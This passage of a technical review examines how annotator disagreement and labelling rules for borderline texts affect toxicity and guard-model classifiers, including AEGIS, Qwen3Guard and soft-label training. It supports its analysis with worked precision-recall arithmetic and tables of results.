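Bin Zia and colleagues also simulated a difference in policy by relabelling as non-toxic every training post on each server's most popular topic, excluding general conversation. Macro-F1 fell by only 4.7%. They attribute the small drop to the labels staying consistent, but it may be simply that the relabelling changed few labels on some servers. Across all the servers' own posts, only 3.3% of those about adult content were toxic, compared with 46.3% of those about human rights. Without the number of changed labels, the 4.7% drop can't be compared with a point on the random curve.

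Classifiers trained on labels from real users did far worse. Some Pleroma users put content warnings on their own posts, and when Bin Zia and colleagues used these warnings as labels, macro-F1 was 0.6 or lower on most servers. The warnings agreed with Perspective's labels barely more often than chance would predict (kappa was 0.01), partly because people also put them on posts such as war news. These classifiers were also tested on different labels, so their low scores don't measure the harm from the training labels alone.

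### Removing the most ambiguous examples

Another way to vary the amount of ambiguity is to start with all the data and remove the most ambiguous part. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, did this for a model that detects pedestrians in street photographs. Their measure of ambiguity works like the disagreement score that Villate-Castillo and colleagues use for toxicity, but also counts annotators who couldn't tell whether an object was a human being:

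ambiguity = 1 − (1 − u) × 2 × |a − 0.5|

Here u is the share of unsure annotators, and a is the share of "yes" among the other answers. The researchers removed training examples that scored 0.65 or more. With five yes-or-no votes, that would remove every example with a 3 to 2 split and keep every example with a 4 to 1 split. But the dataset had no individual votes, so a model estimated how annotators would have answered.

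Removing ambiguous training examples raised precision and F1 and slightly lowered recall, whether or not the test images included ambiguous cases. Schwirten and colleagues examined the detection errors and concluded that these examples had contributed to false alarms.

The exception was pedestrians who were 40% to 80% hidden. The model trained on all the data did better on these by the benchmark's main measure, which weighs missed pedestrians against false alarms. Hidden pedestrians are often ambiguous, so the cut removed a disproportionate number of them. Schwirten and colleagues therefore advise looking at a sample of the examples at several cut-offs before deleting anything.

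The experiment has published training results for only one cut-off, so it can't show where removal stops helping and starts to hurt. The tissue-image results in *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* suggest that such a point exists. Dropping the images with the closest votes helped slightly, but keeping only those with unanimous votes hurt. In toxicity data, the equivalent of the hidden pedestrian might be the mild or veiled insult. A developer who removes disputed texts should check recall on such insults separately.

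In *Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, Keehnen, Kumova Metin and colleagues checked MetaHate, a collection of 36 hate speech datasets, with a tool that flags labels a classifier confidently disagrees with. The tool found 75,483 possible errors. Removing the most suspicious quarter of these raised accuracy from 89.7% to 92.1%, and removing half raised it to 93.9%.

It isn't clear whether Keehnen and colleagues also removed the flagged texts from the test portions. If they did, accuracy would have risen even without better training, because the classifier had got most of the flagged texts wrong. The tool also can't distinguish wrong labels from disputed ones.

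### What random flips can and can't imitate

Randomly flipping labels can show how many careless errors a model tolerates, and how this depends on the model, the amount of data and the rarity of toxic text. The stated error rate is usually too low because the original labels already contain errors. Keehnen and colleagues checked 600 randomly sampled MetaHate texts and judged 12.7% mislabelled. If a researcher randomly flipped 10% of labels with that error rate, about 20% would be wrong.

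Random flips often change labels that annotators agreed on unanimously, as the votes in MD-Agreement show. If the dataset used one randomly chosen vote per tweet instead of the majority of five, about 17% of the labels would change. Two-thirds of the changes would be on tweets with weak agreement and the rest on tweets with mild agreement. None would be on unanimous tweets, whereas flipping 17% of the labels at random would put 42% of the changes there.

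Which labels are wrong can matter as much as how many are wrong. In the experiment with Laya, flipping 20% of labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while swapping 20% between easily confused classes lowered it by 7.4. A simpler classifier lost 6.9 and 10.1 points, respectively. Toxicity classification usually has only two classes, so the nearest equivalent would be to flip labels on texts near the decision boundary.

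Real labeling errors may also be more common in one direction. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed its guard model's apparent mistakes on public safety benchmarks. The developers judged the benchmark label wrong in 77% of cases where it was "harmful" and the model classified the example as "safe", but in only 3% of the opposite cases. They had an interest in siding with their own model, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Flipping labels with equal probability in both directions doesn't reproduce this imbalance.

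Researchers can build more realistic series from annotators' individual votes. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) replaces final labels with those of annotators who dissented. One version picks dissenting labels at random. Another uses all of one annotator's dissenting labels, then all of another's, until enough labels have changed. This keeps the habits of individual annotators, such as being strict about swearing.

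In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki used this approach to train BERT on two tasks with rising shares of dissenting labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dissenting labels | Word classes in tweets | Whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| 10% | 82.1 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 74.5 | 83.8 |
| 30% | 73.0 | 82.0 |

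The first curve drops sharply and then levels off, while the second is nearly flat. Agro and Aldarmaki suggest that many of the sentence pairs in the second task were ambiguous to begin with, so the dissenting label was often as defensible as the original. The second task also had more training examples than the first (363,043 compared with 11,565) and fewer classes (three compared with fifteen), and either difference could have made the decline smaller. So even labels from real annotators don't produce one typical curve, and a toxicity curve would have to be measured on toxicity data. MD-Agreement would suit such an experiment because it has five votes for every tweet.

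## How the label given to borderline cases trades precision against recall

A developer who decides how to label borderline texts usually gives them all the same label, whereas random flips change labels in both directions. Labeling them toxic trains the classifier to flag more texts like them, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. Labeling them not toxic tends to have the opposite effect.

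### One hundred borderline comments

In the earlier example, 250 of 1,000 comments were labelled toxic, and a classifier flagged 200 comments, 180 of them correctly. Suppose 100 of the comments are borderline, and 50 of those are labelled toxic in the test set. Of the other 900, 200 are toxic and 700 are not. The classifier catches 180 of the 200 and wrongly flags 20 of the 700.

If its training taught it to pass every borderline comment, it also misses the 50 toxic ones. That gives the original scores: precision 0.90, recall 0.72 and F1 0.80. If its training taught it to flag them all, it catches those 50 but also flags 50 harmless comments:

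precision = 230 / 300 = 0.77

recall = 230 / 250 = 0.92

F1 = 2 × 0.77 × 0.92 / 1.69 = 0.84

Both classifiers make 90 errors, so both have an accuracy of 0.91. The second has a higher F1 because F1 does not count harmless comments that a classifier correctly passes.

The result also depends on the test set's labels for borderline comments. The table gives precision, recall and F1 for the same two classifiers under three sets of test labels.

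| Borderline comments labelled toxic in the test | Classifier that passes all 100 | Classifier that flags all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90, 0.82, 0.86 | 0.67, 0.91, 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.90, 0.72, 0.80 | 0.77, 0.92, 0.84 |
| 80 | 0.90, 0.64, 0.75 | 0.87, 0.93, 0.90 |

The two F1 scores are equal when about 41 of the 100 comments are labelled toxic. In general, flagging an extra group of texts raises F1 if the toxic proportion of the group is more than half the current F1. More than 40% of the group must be toxic if the current F1 is 0.80, and more than 30% if it is 0.60. Researchers who choose labels or thresholds by F1 will therefore lean towards flagging disputed texts, especially if their classifier is weak.

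### NVIDIA's "needs caution" label

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) compares the two choices on real data. The NVIDIA team collected about 26,000 prompts and chatbot conversations, and at least three annotators labelled each one. Annotators could choose "safe", one or more harm categories, or "needs caution" if they were unsure or lacked context. About 13% of the examples are labelled "needs caution".

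The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model from Meta. They trained the permissive version to treat "needs caution" as safe and the defensive version to treat it as unsafe. They tested both on their own test set and two public ones. "Area" in the table means the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Test set | F1, permissive | F1, defensive | Area, permissive | Area, defensive |
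|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.847 | 0.844 |
| ToxicChat | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| AEGIS | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

The areas are almost identical, so the two versions ranked texts about equally well. Changing the label seems mainly to have moved the scores up or down relative to a fixed threshold. A developer could perhaps get much the same effect by training one model and moving its threshold. Ghosh and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, but the defensive version's lower F1 on the two public test sets probably comes from false alarms. They note that the OpenAI set contains many borderline texts.

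The defensive version leads on AEGIS because it learned to count ambiguous items as unsafe, as the evaluation did. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) reports that NVIDIA's evaluation always counted the 148 test items marked "needs caution" as unsafe. The test set also has 639 unsafe items and 412 safe ones.

Suppose the defensive version flagged all 148 ambiguous items, the permissive version passed them all, and the two agreed on everything else. If the defensive version had an F1 of 0.85, the permissive one would score between 0.71 and 0.75. Its actual score was 0.76, so the ambiguous items could account for the whole difference in F1.

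Zheng and colleagues instead removed "needs caution" items from both training and testing. Their model has only 67 million parameters but reached an F1 of 0.89, the same as NVIDIA's defensive model with 43 billion. The comparison favors the small model because its test set had no ambiguous items.

NVIDIA later enlarged the dataset to 34,248 examples. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) counted "needs caution" as safe in every experiment on this version and left the defensive option for future work. They expect the right choice to depend on the product, since gaming chatbot users would probably tolerate more dark humour than business users. Without a defensive model for comparison, their results can't show how much the permissive choice helped or hurt.

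### How Qwen3Guard gets its "controversial" label

Few of the training examples for Qwen's guard models, called Qwen3Guard, clearly belonged in the "controversial" class, so the developers created the label from disagreements between models:

1. They split the training data into two equal parts, A and B.
2. They trained two models on part A, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. This made one model quicker than the other to call a text unsafe.
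3. They ran both models on part B and labelled a text "controversial" if the two gave conflicting answers.
4. They swapped the parts and repeated the process to find controversial texts in part A.

Because the data was split, no model classified texts it had seen in training, whose labels it might have memorised. In a further round, the developers used a larger model to help correct labelling errors.

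The technical report contradicts itself about step 2. It first says that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a model more permissive, but then describes the strict model, which tends to answer "unsafe", as the one trained with extra safe examples.

In theory, adding training examples of one class makes a model more likely to predict that class. Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives a text a 0.6 probability of being unsafe, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Doubling the number of safe examples halves the odds to 0.75, a probability of 0.43, so the model passes the text. Doubling the number of unsafe examples instead raises the odds to 3, a probability of 0.75, so the model flags it.

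With these ratios, the two models would conflict on every text with a balanced probability between one third and two thirds. Qwen tuned the real ratios on validation data, so the actual range may be wider or narrower. The contradiction is probably a slip in naming the two models and wouldn't affect which texts received the label.

This procedure finds texts near the models' decision boundary. It doesn't count human votes, so the "controversial" texts aren't necessarily the ones people disagree about.

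### Strict and loose modes

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the 8-billion-parameter model on English prompts. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
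| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

The loose mode does better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and the strict mode does better on Aegis, the same pattern as with NVIDIA's two models. Qwen attributes this to different policies behind the benchmarks. Some allow borderline prompts because the chatbot can still answer safely, while others block them before they reach the chatbot. The choice of mode matters much less for chatbot replies, where F1 usually changes by less than two points.

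The published average for these seven benchmarks is 90.0, but it uses the higher-scoring mode on each one, according to a note to the results. The average would be 86.2 with the strict mode throughout and 86.3 with the loose mode. Both are below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, the best competing model in the comparison, which had only one mode.

An earlier version of the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 when trained without the controversial label. When trained with it, the model averaged 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 when taking the better mode for each benchmark. The label didn't improve the average in either fixed mode, but it let operators adapt the model to a known policy, which is useful if they have labelled examples of that policy to test on.

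Choosing the wrong mode can cut a model's F1 by about half. On Arabic prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 was 88.4 in strict mode and 43.5 in loose mode. Unless precision was also poor, an F1 of 43.5 means the model missed roughly 70% of the harmful prompts.

### Whether moving the threshold is enough

If the borderline label only shifts scores, operators could train one model and choose a threshold to suit their policy. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot replies graded on five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. The strict policy counts only benign items as safe, the moderate policy also allows low-severity items, and the loose policy allows moderate-severity ones too.

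Ding and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each policy, using held-out examples. Even so, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one, and BingoGuard, another guard model, had a gap of 15.7% between its best and worst policies. They conclude that changing the threshold doesn't make these models reliable under different policies. One likely reason is that a model trained on yes-or-no labels can be very confident that a text breaks the rules even if the offence is mild, which makes its score a poor measure of severity.

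Part of the drop must come from unsafe items being rarer under the loose policy, though, since that lowers precision. Only a quarter of the items are unsafe under that policy, compared with half under the strict one. A classifier that caught 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones under both policies would have an F1 of 0.90 under the strict policy and 0.82 under the loose one.

Ding and colleagues instead propose training a model to score severity from 0 to 100, with default thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three policies. They report that their model is more accurate than existing ones and varies less between policies.

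### Rules for tied votes in Turkish tweets

Most developers of toxicity classifiers start from annotators' votes and have no "controversial" class, so their rule for combining votes decides which label borderline texts get. Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, compared several rules on about 11,000 Turkish tweets about topics such as refugees and the Israel-Palestine conflict. Three annotators assigned each tweet to "no hate speech" or to one or more of five kinds of hate speech. The researchers later merged the five kinds into one class.

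Ties could occur with three annotators because each category an annotator chose counted as a vote. One annotator who chose two kinds of hate speech could therefore tie with two who chose "no hate speech". The researchers resolved ties in favour of the milder label, in favour of the more severe one, or at random. They also tried a weighted count, in which an annotator who chose two categories gave half a vote to each.

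The table shows macro-F1 for a Turkish version of BERT. The first test set contains only tweets on which all annotators agreed, and the second also includes tweets on which a clear majority agreed.

| Training data | Unanimous test tweets | Unanimous and majority test tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous tweets only | 88.0 | 73.2 |
| Tweets with a clear majority | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| All, ties become "not hateful" | 90.6 | 82.2 |
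| All, ties become "hateful" | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| All, ties become "hateful", weighted count | 84.2 | 84.1 |
| All, ties settled at random | 84.1 | 81.4 |

Dehghan and colleagues got their best result on tweets whose annotators all agreed by resolving ties as "not hateful", and their best result on the broader test by resolving ties as "hateful" with a weighted count. The unanimous tweets are mostly free of hate speech, so a classifier that flags less has an advantage on them. The study reports only macro-F1 and accuracy, so we can't confirm from its results that the two rules traded false alarms for misses.

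The differences between rules may also be partly due to chance. With the weighted count, resolving ties as "not hateful" scored only 84.5 on unanimous tweets, 6.1 points below the unweighted version. Yet the two rules should give most tweets the same label, because in the typical tie two of the three annotators saw no hate speech, so the weighted count also labels the tweet "not hateful". If nearly identical labels can produce a six-point gap, the seven-point gap between the milder and more severe rules is weak evidence.

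The ten-point gain on the broader test from adding majority-labelled tweets to the unanimous ones is more convincing. It appears to conflict with the BERT results on MD-Agreement, where adding disputed tweets lowered F1. But the added Turkish tweets also made the training set larger and brought its share of hate speech closer to that of the broader test set.

A mismatch between training and test labels can also lower a classifier's score when the labels come from different people. Dehghan and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Wich and colleagues divided annotators of abusive language into "optimistic" and "pessimistic" groups. A classifier trained on the optimistic group's labels scored 87.5% against that group's test labels and 64.5% against the pessimistic group's.

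### A rule that favours "toxic" votes

Pachinger and colleagues combined the votes on their relabelled Wikipedia comments using a rule intended to reduce missed cases. A comment counted as not toxic only if it had at most one toxic vote and at least two non-toxic ones. They discarded comments with two toxic votes and two or three non-toxic ones, and labelled nearly all the rest toxic. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached an F1 of 0.90 on the resulting labels.

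They say these labels reduce missed cases by being more sensitive to minority opinions. However, the rule never labels a comment toxic against the majority. With five votes, a 3 to 2 majority for "toxic" labels the comment toxic, as majority vote would, while a 3 to 2 majority for "not toxic" removes the comment from the dataset. Every 3 to 2 comment left in the training data is therefore labeled toxic, which probably does teach the classifier to flag borderline comments.

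The experiment can't show how many more toxic comments such a classifier catches, because Pachinger and colleagues didn't train one on majority labels for comparison. It also can't show how many more false alarms the classifier raises, because the rule also removed the narrowly non-toxic comments from the test data, which an over-sensitive classifier would be most likely to flag by mistake.

In the invented example, the classifier that flags all 100 borderline comments has a precision of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.84. If the evaluator deletes the 50 borderline comments labelled not toxic, both scores rise to 0.92, though the classifier would still flag such comments on a real website.

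### Who bears each error

False alarms mainly harm the people whose comments disappear, and misses mainly harm the targets of abuse. If an operator can put a relative cost on each error, the best cut-off follows from the toxic share. Flagging is better on average when

toxic share > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The cut-off is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 0.25 if a miss is three times as bad, and 0.75 if a false alarm is three times as bad. In the 1,000-comment example, the two F1 scores were equal when 41% of the borderline comments were toxic. Choosing by F1 in that example means treating a miss as about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, regardless of how the operator weighs the two errors.

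This calculation counts every vote equally, but the errors affect some people more than others. Dehghan and colleagues repeat an example from Fleisig and colleagues in which seven people judge the statement "women should just stay in the kitchen". Four men find it inoffensive, while one man and both women find it offensive. Majority vote labels it inoffensive, so a classifier trained on many such labels would learn to pass statements that offend the people they target.

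*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on annotation, cites evidence that changing the make-up of the annotator panel altered 14% of toxicity classifications. That figure doesn't show whether the new classifications were stricter or more lenient, so it doesn't show which kind of error became more common.

Labelling every disputed text toxic wouldn't reliably protect targeted groups, because annotators also dispute some texts in which members of those groups reclaim slurs. A stricter classifier would remove more of these texts, while a more lenient one would expose the same people to more abuse. To know which harm is larger, an operator would need error rates for each group, as both authors and targets.

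A third label can avoid forcing the decision. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a system could warn about borderline content instead of blocking it, and a website could send such content to a human moderator. Both approaches work only if the classifier recognises borderline cases. Muhumuza and colleagues found that BERT, trained on HateXplain's majority labels, had an average confidence of 0.71 when it misjudged posts on the boundary between hate speech and offensive language. A website that sent moderators only posts with confidence below 0.6, for example, could miss many of these errors.

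## Training methods that keep the disagreement

Majority voting gives a comment the same training label whether the vote was 2 to 1 or unanimous. Several training methods use the individual votes instead, which can raise a classifier's accuracy, so that more of its verdicts are right, or improve its calibration, so that its scores match how people vote. If a well-calibrated classifier scores a group of comments at 0.7, about 70% of people would call those comments toxic. Calibration can improve without any verdict changing, for example when the score of a disputed comment drops from 0.95 to 0.65.

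### Weighting examples by agreement

The smallest change keeps the hard label but makes disputed examples count for less. A developer could take the disagreement score d of Villate-Castillo and colleagues, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and use it to shrink each example's loss:

weighted loss = (1 − d) × hard-label loss

One method weights each training example by the difference between the majority and minority votes, divided by the total number of votes. A unanimous example has a weight of 1, a 4 to 1 vote 0.6, a 2 to 1 vote 0.33 and a 3 to 2 vote 0.2. The classifier still outputs an ordinary toxicity score. Giving weak-agreement examples a weight of zero would be the same as removing them. Removing such tweets from MD-Agreement raised BERT's F1 only slightly, so partial weights probably wouldn't improve F1 much either.

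Weighting also worsens calibration. Suppose three people vote on each of many similar comments with a toxic share of 0.6. Majority labels give a score of 0.65, as calculated earlier. These weights raise it to 0.69, because unanimous votes count three times as much as 2 to 1 votes and favor "toxic" by a wider margin than 2 to 1 votes do.

### The loss for a 2 to 1 vote

If two of three annotators call a comment toxic, the hard label is y = 1 and the soft label is y = 0.667. For a score of 0.9, the cross-entropy losses are

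hard-label loss = −ln(0.9) = 0.11

soft-label loss = −[0.667 × ln(0.9) + 0.333 × ln(0.1)] = 0.07 + 0.77 = 0.84

| Score | Hard-label loss | Soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.667 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

If the classifier gives an example a score of 0.9, training on the hard label of 1 raises the score further, because the gradient p − y (score minus label) is −0.1. Training on the soft label of about 0.67 lowers the score, because the gradient is +0.23.

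When annotators disagree, the soft-label loss never reaches zero. If two-thirds of them label a comment toxic, the minimum loss is 0.64. The amount above the minimum is the KL divergence, which researchers use to measure how far a model's scores are from the annotators' votes. For this comment, a score of 0.9 gives a KL divergence of 0.20.

Majority labels push scores away from 0.5 but don't move the decision boundary. Soft labels remove that push, so in theory they improve calibration without changing which texts are classified as toxic. They can improve accuracy only when training data is limited, where memorising a label of 0.67 presumably harms a model's predictions on similar texts less than memorising a label of 1.

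A soft label from only three votes is rough, because even a comment that nearly everyone finds toxic can split the votes 2 to 1.

### What soft labels improved in experiments

The results mostly match the theory. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on top of fixed pretrained models, once with soft labels and once with majority labels, and averaged ten runs of each.

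| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, hard and soft | KL divergence, hard and soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8%, 55.3% | 0.367, 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0%, 52.0% | 0.430, 0.361 |
| Photographs, many of them ambiguous | 50 | 78.5%, 78.1% | 0.596, 0.406 |

Accuracy rose clearly on one dataset and stayed about the same on the other two, while the KL divergence fell on all three. Singh and colleagues report an average fall of 32%, but the figures in their table give falls of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%.

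Some of the reported benefit of soft labels may come from having more votes, because the extra votes collected to make soft labels also make majority labels more reliable. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects on relabelled images and finds that soft labels mainly improve calibration on the images that people label differently.

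A model with a lower KL divergence may still fail to identify the texts people dispute. *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) compares the uncertainty of BERT and two similar models with disagreement among annotators. The models were trained on 4,674 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled as hateful or not by about three annotators. They also had to pick out the disputed posts, which were 45.9% of the total.

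| Training | Correlation with disagreement | KL divergence | Errors in picking out disputed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.04 | 3.26 | 44.1% |
| Hard labels, label smoothing | 0.05 | 0.38 | 48.0% |
| Hard labels, average of five models | 0.07 | 1.92 | 42.9% |
| Soft labels | 0.38 | 0.36 | 37.4% |

Label smoothing softens every training label by the same amount, regardless of how the annotators voted. It lowered the KL divergence almost as much as real soft labels did, but the models were no better at telling disputed posts from clear ones because they had only become less confident about all posts. A program that called every post undisputed would be wrong 45.9% of the time, barely worse than the model trained on hard labels.

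Training on soft labels worked much better on this test, but still gave wrong results for more than a third of the posts. The correlation matters more than the KL divergence for a website that wants to send disputed posts to moderators, and only the models trained on the votes did reasonably well on these posts.

### One output per annotator

Soft labels record how many annotators dissented but not which ones. A model with one output per annotator keeps each person's labels separate. A shared language model processes the text, and a separate final layer for each annotator, called a head, predicts that person's label. The loss is the cross-entropy between each head's prediction and the label its annotator gave. To classify a new text, the model usually averages the heads' predictions.

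Muhumuza and colleagues compared this design with hard and soft labels on HateXplain, using the same version of BERT and three passes through the data for each model. The third model had 106 heads, one for each annotator with at least 50 training posts. The first six rows give accuracy against the majority label.

| Test posts | Hard labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
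| All | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Unanimous votes | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Split votes | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Split only between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Split, majority "hate speech" | 0.743 | 0.730 | 0.760 |
| Split, majority "offensive" | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Mean confidence when wrong at the hate/offensive boundary | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels did not significantly change accuracy on any group of split posts. The separate heads did best on unanimous posts and worst on split ones, and they got only a quarter of the disputed "offensive" posts right.

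Confidence on boundary errors fell with each step away from hard labels. Muhumuza and colleagues count this as better calibration, and it probably is for soft labels, since the loss formula predicts it. But they report confidence only for errors, and the label smoothing result shows that a model can become less confident on its errors by becoming less confident on all examples.

### Whether the remedy lies in annotation

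Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to training can repair these labels and that the fix has to come during annotation. They propose replacing the line between "offensive" and "hate speech" with a graded scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5. They also want annotators to come from the communities that posts target and to receive fair pay, content warnings and mental-health support, because reading abuse about one's own group does harm. Their third proposal, that websites using the model flag disputed posts for human review, doesn't require new annotation.

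The experiment only weakly supports such a general conclusion. It covers one dataset and one model family, and one of its three failed remedies is ordinary hard-label training, so it tested only two alternatives.

Measuring performance by accuracy is a bigger problem. On posts that divide people 60 to 40, the highest accuracy a model can expect against 2 to 1 votes is 60%, the same as for the 3 to 2 votes in MD-Agreement. Accuracy on split posts was 58% with both hard and soft labels, so there may have been little room for improvement, and even a model that estimated everyone's opinion perfectly could have scored the same.

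Averaging the heads also discards much of what they learned. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide minority views and suggest letting operators weight annotators by demographic group, but HateXplain's data doesn't allow this. The average may also match the test labels poorly, because it gives an annotator with 50 training posts the same weight as one with thousands, although the busiest annotators supplied most of the votes behind those labels. This could partly explain the low accuracy on "offensive" posts.

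Other evidence does support better annotation. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, which no training method can do. Recruiting from targeted communities would change whose judgements count, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce disagreement, since Chance and colleagues found very low agreement within such communities. A graded scale wouldn't make people choose the same number either, but it would record small differences as small. Muhumuza and colleagues predict that it would also narrow the gap between unanimous and split posts, and this prediction is easy to test.

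### Fourteen methods on six datasets

A much broader comparison is more favourable to training on the votes. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen training methods on six datasets, with models of two sizes. The texts are in English and Arabic, and the annotators include both crowdworkers and experts. According to *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), an account by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that took part in the work, two simple methods usually did best: training on soft labels and using every annotator's label as a separate training example.

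These two methods are nearly the same. A comment with a 2 to 1 vote becomes three examples labelled 1, 1 and 0, whose average loss is

−[ln(p) + ln(p) + ln(1 − p)] / 3

This is the soft-label loss for y = 0.667, except that a text with ten votes counts more than a text with three unless the developer corrects for it.

The study doesn't contradict the HateXplain result, because it mostly measured something different. Kurniawan and colleagues scored models on how well their outputs matched the whole set of votes. Their preferred measure, soft micro F1, is based on fuzzy set theory, in which a text can belong partly to each class. Overlap is usually calculated by taking the smaller of two values for each class, here the model's output and the share of votes. On a 2 to 1 vote for "toxic", a model that outputs 0.9 for "toxic" and 0.1 for "not toxic" overlaps with the votes by 0.667 + 0.1 = 0.77,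 while a model that outputs 0.667 for "toxic" overlaps fully. Accuracy would score both models the same.

To check that soft micro F1 reflects something people care about, the researchers had lawyers compare the outputs of different training methods on requests for legal help. The lawyers' choices and soft micro F1 ranked the methods similarly. This check used one private dataset, so the result may not carry over to toxicity. The researchers also found that an established score that compares distributions can be misleadingly high.

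Training methods that keep annotators' votes may also make classifiers fairer. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods improved fairness in some configurations, even without any step designed to remove bias.

### Learning how much to trust each vote

Plain soft labels give every annotator equal weight, including careless ones. In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead train a second network to weight the votes. They also want to stop the classifier from relying on misleading cues. For example, the phrase "I must remind you that" is common in harmless chatbot replies, so a classifier may pass a harmful reply that contains it.

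Their method needs the votes, 1,000 examples with trusted labels, and a division of those examples into groups by topic and label. Training repeats four steps:

1. The second network reads a text and gives each annotator's vote a weight. The weighted votes form the soft label.
2. The classifier takes a trial step that lowers its cross-entropy loss on these soft labels.
3. The method measures the trial classifier's loss on each trusted group and adjusts the weights to lower the loss of the worst group.
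4. The classifier takes a real step using the new weights.

Learned weights can give one annotator more influence than a majority. If two annotators with weights of 0.2 each vote "toxic" and a third with a weight of 0.6 votes "not toxic", the soft label for "toxic" is 0.4.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on user questions sorted into 15 categories and on chatbot replies labelled toxic or not. Three people and three language models annotated each text. The table gives average accuracy across the groups, then accuracy on the worst group, both in percent.

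| Training | Questions | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous labels only | 30.6, 12.9 | 79.7, 61.3 |
| Majority vote | 73.8, 66.6 | 79.2, 59.6 |
| One model per annotator, then a vote | 70.7, 56.6 | 81.1, 57.9 |
| Plain soft labels | 74.8, 67.7 | 85.5, 62.6 |
| Learned soft labels | 78.4, 69.4 | 89.8, 77.8 |
| Trusted examples only, trained for the worst group | 65.3, 54.1 | 85.0, 67.1 |

Here even plain soft labels raised average accuracy, by one point on questions and six on replies. This may be partly because six annotators can tie at 3 to 3, and a soft label of 0.5 records the tie without forcing a choice between the two labels. Training on unanimous labels alone failed badly on questions, probably because six annotators choosing among 15 categories seldom all agree, which left few examples.

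The learned weights gave the best results on both tasks but took about twice as much computation. Some of the gain must come from the trusted labels, which the majority-vote and plain soft-label models didn't have. On replies, a classifier trained on 1,000 trusted examples alone did better than one trained on more than 28,000 examples with majority labels.

The method also assumes that each text has one correct label and that at least one annotator chose it. It uses disagreement to decide which annotators to trust, which makes sense when the disagreement comes from careless votes. When people truly differ about a comment, the method would learn the view of whoever supplied the trusted labels.

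### A separate class for polarised texts

In *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024) put disputed texts in a separate class if their ratings are polarised, meaning that the ratings have two separate peaks and aren't merely spread out.

The polarisation score nDFU measures how far a set of ratings departs from having a single peak. Suppose ten people rate a comment from 1 (civil) to 5 (very toxic), and the shares choosing each rating are 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The highest share is at 1. If that were the only peak, the shares would not rise moving away from it, but here they rise by 0.1 and then by 0.2. nDFU is the largest such rise divided by the highest share, so it is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Ratings with a single peak score 0.

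This measure requires at least three ordered ratings, because a two-point scale has no middle rating where a gap could appear. It would therefore find nothing in a yes-or-no dataset such as MD-Agreement. On HateXplain's three classes, two votes for "normal" and one for "hate speech" would score 0.5, but any split between the neighbouring classes "offensive" and "hate speech" would score 0.

Texts above a chosen score go into a third class, "polarised", and the rest keep their majority label of toxic or civil. The classifier learns all three with ordinary cross-entropy. When it classifies a new text, it ignores the "polarised" output and predicts toxic or civil, whichever scores higher.

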